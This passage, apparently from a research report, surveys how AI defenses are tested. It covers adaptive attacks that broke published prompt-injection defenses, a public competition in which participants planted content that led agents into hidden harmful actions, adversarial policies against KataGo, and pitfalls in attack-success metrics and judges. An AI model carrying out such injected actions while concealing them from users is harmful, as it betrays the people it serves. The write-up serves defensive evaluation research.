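OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 mainly with attackers it had trained itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses developed by other people, using an attack method chosen to suit each one. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but more than 90 percent of the new attacks succeeded against most of the 12.

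The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups, used automatic search, reinforcement learning and an online competition with more than 500 people. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had only exploited flaws in the scoring. The table gives the results of the automatic attacks.

| How the defense works | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
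|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Adds instructions to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trains the model on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
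| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Runs a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Each defense was tested the way its own developers had tested it, so the table can't rank them. The comparison with fixed attacks is more informative. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, and as little as 1 percent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Those rates were accurate for the standard attacks, but they were almost no guide to how the defenses would perform against an attacker who had studied them.

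Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all trained the protected model on examples of attacks, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues blame the examples, which they compare to the fixed or weak attacks once used to train image classifiers. Training gave those classifiers real protection only when it computed new attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack it used. This is an argument for co-training, and Wallace and colleagues, whose team included Nasr, cite Nasr and colleagues' paper to argue for a trained attacker.

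The 12 included none of the co-trained language models from the small-scale experiments. The closest was Data Sentinel, a detector trained against worst-case attacks. Its developers reported that it missed almost none, even when the attacks adapted. The new attacker got past it every time and could redirect the protected model about as well as without the detector. Data Sentinel is only one narrow detector, but the result shows that training against one adversary doesn't guarantee protection from a different one.

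People did even better than the automatic attacks. In a selected set of scenarios, the human participants broke every one, automatic search broke 69 percent, and fixed attacks broke none. The comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any of several hundred people broke it. But a public service can also be attacked by many people, and only one has to succeed. GPT-Red has since outperformed human attackers in one setting, so a similar test today would need both human and automatic attackers.

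### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which members of the public attacked 13 models from nine companies. Gray Swan ran the competition in late 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. After the organizers removed duplicates, 271,588 attempts by 464 participants remained, of which 8,648 had succeeded.

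In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task such as sorting email, and the participant could alter one piece of outside material that the agent was about to read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

Every model failed against some attacks. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 percent. The rate was 4.8 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5 percent, the highest, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack against Opus in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

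These rates exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed in its answer. With those included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The more robust models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in between 1 and 3 percent.

The competition doesn't test OpenAI's co-training, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 came out before the company began using attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. Its results suggest that training matters more than general ability. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro get similar scores on a hard science test but had very different attack success rates, and across all the models the link between ability and robustness was too weak to distinguish from chance. But SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injections, was among the open-weight models that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally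 less robust.

### Which attacks carried over

The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see whether they transferred. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. However, only 44 attacks had beaten Opus, and the transfer rates may have been inflated because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another.

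About 67 attacks in the whole collection, or 2.5 percent, succeeded against Opus. The rerun included attacks that had already succeeded against each model in the competition, and at least half of those that had beaten Opus worked again, accounting for at least 22 of the 67. Old attacks on other models were therefore a poor guide to Opus's weaknesses, whereas people attacking it directly had found about 60 successful attacks. For the same reason, GPT-5.6's perfect score against recorded attacks from this competition is weaker evidence of its robustness than it appears.

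Some attacks worked in many settings. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues think this points to a weakness in how developers teach models to follow instructions, and that one company's fixes wouldn't remove it.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A three-week bug bounty against agents in commercial use is also under way. Repeating the competition keeps the attacks current, but the models, scenarios and participants all change between rounds, so a lower success rate in a later round wouldn't show which change caused it.

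### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers a more controlled test of what happens when developers fix a weakness and attackers try again. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its parameters.

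The first adversary exploited the way KataGo ended its games. Its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9 percent of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule about when KataGo could end a game, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games even when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps before each move, well beyond what it needs to beat the best human players.

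Both adversaries were bad at Go. Human amateurs could beat them, even though the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. Balduzzi and colleagues described this kind of cycle. Other researchers had argued that such cycles matter less in games like Go as players improve, but this one remained even after self-play had made KataGo far better than humans.

### Repairing KataGo again and again

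In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on a small share of games that started from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo searching only 32 steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps. They thought that giving KataGo much more training of this kind might eventually make it too expensive to exploit.

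In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that idea and two other defenses. They kept attacking KataGo as its developers added more positions, ran their own rounds of attack and repair, and built a Go program with a different type of neural network.

In each of the nine rounds of repeated training, the defender played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. The researchers then froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it. With enough search, each defender learned to beat the adversary it had trained against more than 95 percent of the time.

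The table shows how new adversaries did against the repaired programs. Compute figures are in days on one V100, an older graphics processor, and include the compute used for any earlier adversary the new one was built from.

| Program attacked | Adversary's wins at 4,096 search steps | Adversary's wins with deeper search | Cost of adversary (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, unrepaired | 97% | 72% at 10 million steps | 2,223 |
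| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 3,378 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 |
| After nine rounds, next adversary in the series | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4% | Not reported | 1,401 |

KataGo's own repairs didn't make it steadily harder to beat. The May 2024 version had more than twice as much training on these positions as the May 2023 version, yet its adversary won more often than the May 2023 version's adversary had. The newer adversary was a retrained copy of the earlier one, and the retraining took only about 293 GPU-days. Another adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps by exploiting a mistake unrelated to rings, although deeper search reduced its success.

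The nine rounds of training protected the defender more. The separately trained adversary won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 steps, which is still a superhuman setting, but almost none when it searched 4,096. Only the adversary that continued the series won regularly at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues emphasize that adversary's 90 percent win rate, but that was against a defender using less search than in the table.

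That protection made the final defender weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 steps each, it lost 66 percent of its games to the unrepaired KataGo it had started from. The researchers had expected some loss of skill and accepted it for the sake of robustness. Some co-trained language models similarly became more robust but less helpful.

The nine rounds in the Go experiment also show a limit of pairing attackers and defenders from different points in a run, which is one of the checks on GPT-Red's training. In a similar check, the Go adversaries and defenders could generally beat all earlier opponents from the other side, but new adversaries still beat the final defender. A defender can therefore improve steadily against earlier attackers from its own training run and still be open to attacks that the run never explored.

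### Why the repairs didn't generalize

The third defense tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board and so might have trouble recognizing large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary still won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 search steps, so the older type of network can't be the whole cause.

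KataGo's developer offers another explanation in an online discussion of the study, *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, so the program trains on few examples, and they vary enormously in size, surroundings and what lies inside. An adversary that finds one or two variations that work has little reason to look for others, so fixing the program's weakness to those variations leaves its weakness to the rest. The adversary's focus on a few variations resembles the diversity collapse of AdvGRPO's attacker.

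Later work has reduced the weakness without showing that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network and cut the original adversary's estimated chance of success from 70.44 to 23.91 percent, measured on games the adversary had already played. KataGo's first repair also worked well against that adversary, but it stopped working well after Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary.

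In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than any human. In a July 2026 match against it, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin lost the first game badly but won the match 2–1 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to play nonsense (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke seems to have been describing the known attack and presented no new games, so his remarks aren't evidence about the latest versions.

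The pattern also appears outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests on the fighting game Street Fighter, in which agents trained against opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone. But a newly trained exploiter still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time, and none was close to an equilibrium strategy.

### Attackers with unusual advantages

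The attackers in these tests had advantages that many real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. They also gave some attacks the detector's confidence scores. Participants in the public competition saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. An attacker who can respond to the agent over several exchanges might do better.

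Some of these advantages were unnecessary. Attacks that used no knowledge of how MELON worked still succeeded against it 76 percent of the time. One of the Go researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records. Without computer help, this researcher won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

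The Go adversary also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it had not trained against either. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally have no chance. An attacker can evidently train on a system it can inspect and then use what it learned against one it can't.

### Is a higher attack cost enough?

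A defense that an attacker can eventually beat may still be worth having if the attack becomes expensive. Tseng and colleagues define this form of robustness as a quantity:

training-compute robustness at level p = the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins at least a share 1 − p of its games

The adversary may use no more computing power per move than the defender. The minimum cost of training an adversary that wins half its games (p = 0.5) can't exceed the cost of training the defender, because an equally good copy of the defender would do that well. Experiments can only set upper limits on this minimum. A successful attack shows that it is no higher than what the attacker spent, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because a better method might have succeeded for less.

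By this measure, the nine rounds seem to have helped. The adversary that won most of its games at 4,096 steps took about three times as much compute to train as the one that had beaten the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this was 26 percent of the compute used to train the defender, but most of the defender's compute went to learning ordinary Go. The nine rounds added only about 6,600 GPU-days, less than the 7,337 used for the adversary that beat the resulting defender. The two figures overlap, however, because both include the earlier adversaries in the series.

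Making attacks harder to discover offers less protection when they spread easily. After one team discovered the ring attack, human players could use it without repeating that work. The 63 similar prompt injections worked on nine models after one participant had found the basic form. In such cases, only the first attacker has to discover the method. The added difficulty offers more protection when every target needs its own attack and the reward for breaking one is small.

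Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day. They contrast this with encryption, which would take more computing power to break than anyone has. No defense discussed here comes near that level. A business might reasonably accept less if it can notice an attack and limit the loss, as it does with a safe that a skilled burglar could open in an hour.

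Defenders also need less computing power than attackers once they know about an attack. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy." Every adversary faced a frozen program, whereas a company can update a model after it detects an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenders that keep learning while in use. Such a defender would still be exposed until someone noticed the first successful attack. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, defenders could learn from each tournament, but the best attacker in the third tournament still won more than half of its conversations.

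### How far the Go results apply to language models

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be an easy case for robustness because the rules limit an attacker's moves, the program is superhuman, and human players can easily learn to counter the ring attack. If repeated training fails in Go, they argue, it will probably be harder to make systems robust in more open-ended settings. Language is one such setting, because an attacker can phrase a request in practically endless ways.

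There are also reasons to expect better results from language models. KataGo's original training used only copies of itself, and the nine rounds added one line of adversaries, each built from the last. GPT-Red trained against a population of defenders, which pushed it toward more varied attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that policy-space response oracles, the population method of Lanctot and colleagues, might discover weaknesses like the ring without human help, but they didn't test it.

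A Go program also has to keep playing, and losing one large group can lose it the game. A language model can often refuse a suspicious step and carry on with the rest of its task, so it has the kind of safe option that co-training theory relies on. Developers can also add protection outside the model. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do and preventing untrusted text from controlling its actions, so that security doesn't depend on the model recognizing every attack.

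## Measures for scoring attackers and defenders that change together

The Go defenders could beat almost every attacker they faced in training, but new attackers still beat them. So a developer can't judge a model by its success against its current training partner, even though training produces that score automatically.

Each side's score depends on both players. If an attacker keeps succeeding half the time, both sides may be improving equally, neither may be improving, or both may be returning to old strategies. Simione and Nolfi (2019) make this point about simulated predator and prey robots that evolve against each other in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. A defender's score can also rise because its attacker got worse. *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs* describes disengagement, in which one side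 wins so often that the scores no longer guide improvement on either side.

### Tables across training stages

Researchers can tell these cases apart by saving copies of both models at several stages of training and testing every attacker against every defender. The two tables below use invented numbers. Each entry is the percentage of attacks that succeed.

In this invented run, both sides make lasting progress:

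| | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Middle attacker | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Late attacker | 90% | 70% | 50% |

In this one, also invented, they go around in a cycle:

| | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Middle attacker | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Late attacker | 10% | 90% | 50% |

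Every attacker succeeds 50 percent of the time against the defender from its own stage, so both runs would produce the same flat training curve. The late defender stops 90 percent of the early attacker's attempts in the run with lasting progress, but only 10 percent in the run that cycles. In the cycling run, the middle defender had learned to resist the early attacker, but the late defender lost that ability while learning to resist the middle attacker.

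Detecting the cycle requires testing early models against late ones. Comparing only neighboring stages would miss it, because in both runs each new attacker does better against the previous defender, and each new defender does better against the previous attacker. These gains are even larger in the run that cycles.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress: local (against current opponents), historical (against earlier ones) and global (against all possible ones). A table of results between models and opponents from different stages of a run measures historical progress well. It also gives some indication of global progress, because early models face opponents from later in the run. Wallace and colleagues used such a table to check that GPT-Red was improving.

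However, the table can't include strategies that the run never found. It can also miss a cycle if the models return to the same strategies between one saved copy and the next.

A full table can correct a false impression of robustness, as it did in the Go experiments by Tseng and colleagues. Three adversaries in their series did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, which made those defenders look robust. But the last adversary in the series beat every defender, including the three that had looked robust. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had become stuck during training.

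Reducing the table to a ranking loses information. In a "master tournament", the best model of each generation plays the best of every other generation, and models are ranked by wins. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) points out that a model with 499 wins in 500 matches would rank above one with 498 even if it lost their direct match. The paper's alternative, the dominance tournament, adds a model to a list only if it beats every model already there. This takes fewer matches, but a model on the list may still lose to one that was left off.

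### Held-out attackers

Nolfi and Pagliuca recommend estimating global progress by testing models against opponents from independent training runs. They compare training methods with a "cross-test", which pairs the best models from one method's runs with the best opponents from other runs. Paulus and colleagues similarly tested Self-RedTeam's defender against AdvGame's attacker.

Past opponents are a poor substitute for independent ones. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which robots evolved against an archive of all their past opponents. The robots kept improving against the archive but ended up less effective than robots evolved without it. Simione and Nolfi attribute such results to a lack of variety among the archived opponents, which leads the robots to overfit to them.

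Opponents no longer count as held out once results against them influence training. Simione and Nolfi's method regularly tests robots against opponents they didn't train with, then discards robots that improved only against their training opponents. This is a sensible way to train, but a fair final test needs a new set of opponents. A developer who saves many versions of a model and releases the one that does best against held-out attackers also needs new attackers for the final test.

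A held-out attacker may also be too weak to expose a defender's weaknesses. At 4,096 search steps, the final Go defender almost always beat a separately trained adversary but lost most of its games to the next adversary in the original series. Testing against only the separate adversary would have made the defender look almost safe. Since a real attacker can choose the best available method, the result against the strongest attacker matters more than the average result across attackers.

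### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a player could lose to an opponent trained or designed specifically to beat it. For a defender in a two-player zero-sum game:

exploitability = defender's average result at equilibrium − its average result against the best possible opponent

The exploitability of a pair of strategies is the average amount each side could gain by switching to its best response. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure because tests against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but have serious flaws of their own.

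In the earlier game with three types of attack and one guard, a defender that always guards against A loses one point per round to an attacker that uses B. At equilibrium it would lose two thirds of a point, so its exploitability is one third. A defender that guards at random has zero exploitability, but two thirds of attacks succeed. A defender with zero exploitability is doing as well as the game allows, which may not be good enough for a real service.

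Match results can greatly understate a player's exploitability, meaning how much it would lose to the best possible opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a player for a small poker game, and it lost 0.72 points per game to a near-equilibrium opponent. The best possible opponent would have won about 2.39 points per game. By that measure, the trained player was slightly worse than one that chose its moves at random. The near-equilibrium opponent won less because equilibrium play guards against losses but doesn't target an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

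Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in fairly small games. In larger games, Timbers and colleagues freeze the player and train a new opponent to beat it. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defenses provide the same kind of evidence for language models.

A low figure may therefore reflect a weak attacker. In chess, the new opponent learned to beat a version of the program saved after 50,000 training steps but not those saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. A high figure can also mislead. In Go, their opponent won by exploiting the way the program ended its games. The computer's scoring rules did not remove dead stones. Human players would have removed them and counted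 the same positions as wins for the program.

Exploitability also gives a strong player with one flaw the same score as a hopeless player. If one line of play always beats a chess master, the master is exactly as exploitable as someone who resigns every game. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training it takes to find the flaw. Tseng and colleagues later did this for Go by measuring the computing power needed to train a successful adversary.

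### Ratings and cycles

Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a single number, r, and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

Under Elo, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76 percent of the time. But one rating per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) notes that rock, paper and scissors would all receive the same rating, so Elo would give each side a 50 percent chance in every match between them, even though the winner of each match is certain.

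Three Go programs formed a real cycle, in which each tended to beat one of the others and lose to the other. They were Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network to judge positions and one using a policy network to suggest moves.

| Result | Actual rate | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
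| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo to handle cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Their version gives each player two extra numbers, and it gave the right favorite in all three pairings.

Ratings also depend on who takes part. Suppose A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. All three deserve the same rating. If someone enters a second copy of C, B gains another easy opponent and A gains another difficult one, so B's rating rises above A's. In an attack-defense tournament, several near-identical attackers would similarly raise the rating of any defender that happened to stop them.

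Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which scores each player against the mixture of players that is hardest to beat. Copies of a player share its weight in that mixture, so adding more copies doesn't change the scores. But the scores depend on which players are available, and a small change in the results can abruptly shift the weights.

Elo can mispredict win rates even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. The order is clear, but ratings that fit the first two results would give A only about a 57 percent chance against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are more like this example, with a consistent order but win rates that don't combine as Elo assumes, though it also mentions cycles in the video games StarCraft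 II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II.

### Conditions for comparing attack success rates

These measures are no better than the individual results they summarize. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can compare attack success rates only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately.

Unequal numbers of attempts are a common reason success rates aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined a study that reported an 89 percent success rate for its new jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one. The older method got one response to each harmful request, while the new one got 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. If each response had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful about 98 percent of the time.

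Chouldechova and colleagues sent a small Llama 2 model each harmful request 50 times without disguising it. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response was harmful. Another study, which used a different judge, had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against the same model. A new attack therefore needs to do better than repeating the plain request the same number of times. The amount of computation the defender uses matters too, since deeper search protected the Go programs against some adversaries.

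A successful attack also has to cause a real failure, using means that a real attacker would have. OpenAI's rules for training GPT-Red enforced the requirement for realistic means, but it is easy to overlook whether the failure is real. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten requests that a jailbreak study had classed as forbidden political activity and found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

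Defense rates should be paired with a check that the system still works. In the matches between copies of Claude, fewer than half of the defenders that repaired a flaw also kept their services fully available. The check can also be too weak, since many AI-written patches that passed in tests were still wrong.

### Counting different attacks

To measure how diverse an attacker's attacks are, evaluators have to decide what makes two attacks different. Amazon's 2025 contest compared their wording, so rephrasing the same attack could raise the diversity score. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into known tactics, which avoids counting rewordings as new attacks but misses any tactic that isn't on the list.

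Simione and Nolfi group opponents by results, treating two as similar if the same robots do well against both. Grouping attackers this way would show whether they exploit different weaknesses, however they phrase their attacks. Wallace and colleagues used similar reasoning when they took attacks that had beaten one defender and tried them on eight others. The method needs a varied set of defenders, because two very different attackers will look identical if they both beat every defender.

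Attacks that seem nearly identical to people may also differ in how hard they are for a model to stop. Human players saw the ring attacks in Tseng and colleagues' series as minor variations on one strategy, all about equally easy to counter, but the Go program could learn to stop some and still lose to others. Counting these attacks as one strategy correctly shows that the adversaries explored a narrow range, but it hides how poorly the defender generalized.

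### Judge error

A judge's mistakes can make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the measured rate depends on the true attack success rate, α:

measured rate = α × (share of real successes the judge detects) + (1 − α) × (share of failed attacks it counts as successes)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent. The rates differ because the judge makes different errors on each system. On the first, it detects 76 percent of successful attacks and counts 16 percent of failed ones as successes. On the second, it detects 90 percent of successful attacks and counts 30 percent of failed ones as successes. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem, so they recommend reporting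 its performance separately for each system and attack method.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the errors automatic judges make when labeling outputs from models under attack. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and collected outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful. People labeled 6,642 of these outputs and found only 1,437 (about 22 percent) harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other safety judges did only slightly better than chance.

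An attack that makes many attempts has more chances to trigger a false alarm. One method in the study could make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The study overstates how often judges err in ordinary use, because its sample leaves out plain refusals and everything else the first judge marked safe. For the same reason, it can't show how many harmful outputs that judge missed. The labelers also rated whether a model was willing to help, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so some disagreements may be about what counts as harmful.

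Even so, the results suggest that a second judge helps but is not enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers with one judge and tested them with another, but the second, the HarmBench classifier, was one of the four that did poorly in the study. Adding more judges may not solve the problem, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On outputs that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge was right only 17 percent of the time. People therefore need to check at least a sample of the results, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.6 on recorded human attacks.

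### Uncertainty

Small tests leave a wide range of possible success rates. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the original Go adversary won none of 50 games against the repaired KataGo, but its true win rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Their retrained adversary won 17.5 percent of its games against a much deeper search, but it played only 40, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 33 percent.

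More games would narrow these ranges, but they wouldn't show whether retraining from the start would give the same result. Bullwinkel and colleagues got very different results from three runs when they didn't prepare the attacker first. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each in their data-theft test and reported the full range of results. Three runs can show that a result is unstable, but they give only a rough idea of how much it varies.

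### One combined score or several separate ones

A contest needs a single score to name a winner, and most training methods need one to decide which behavior to reinforce. A well-designed combined score also prevents competitors from succeeding by neglecting part of the task, which was Price and colleagues' aim in the 2016 contest.

Very different systems can receive the same combined score. Under Amazon's 2025 formula, a defender that stops 90 percent of attacks and keeps 90 percent of its usefulness scores 59, as does one that stops only 59 percent of attacks but remains fully useful. A company might want the more secure model for an assistant that can make payments, and the more useful one for an assistant that only answers questions.

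Combining scores can also make one of them almost irrelevant. Suppose several attempts at the same attack score anywhere from 0 to 1 for success, but only from 0.80 to 0.85 for following the assigned strategy. If training adds the two scores, success accounts for nearly all the differences between the totals. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this by putting each type of reward on a common scale before adding them. They also track the defender's safety and helpfulness separately, so they can stop one from improving at the other's expense.

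Separate scores show such trade-offs, but they may not produce a clear ranking, and a developer can advertise whichever score looks best. The developer has a lot of choice when the defense rate depends heavily on how it is defined, as it did in Balassone and colleagues' matches. Choosing the main measure before the test limits this choice. Nash averaging also limits it by calculating the weights from the results, but Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reasons to prefer different weights.

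Contest organizers and researchers can publish both separate and combined scores. Readers can calculate a combined score from separate results, but not the reverse. Records of individual attempts are the most useful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterward without such records, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing data weren't detailed enough.
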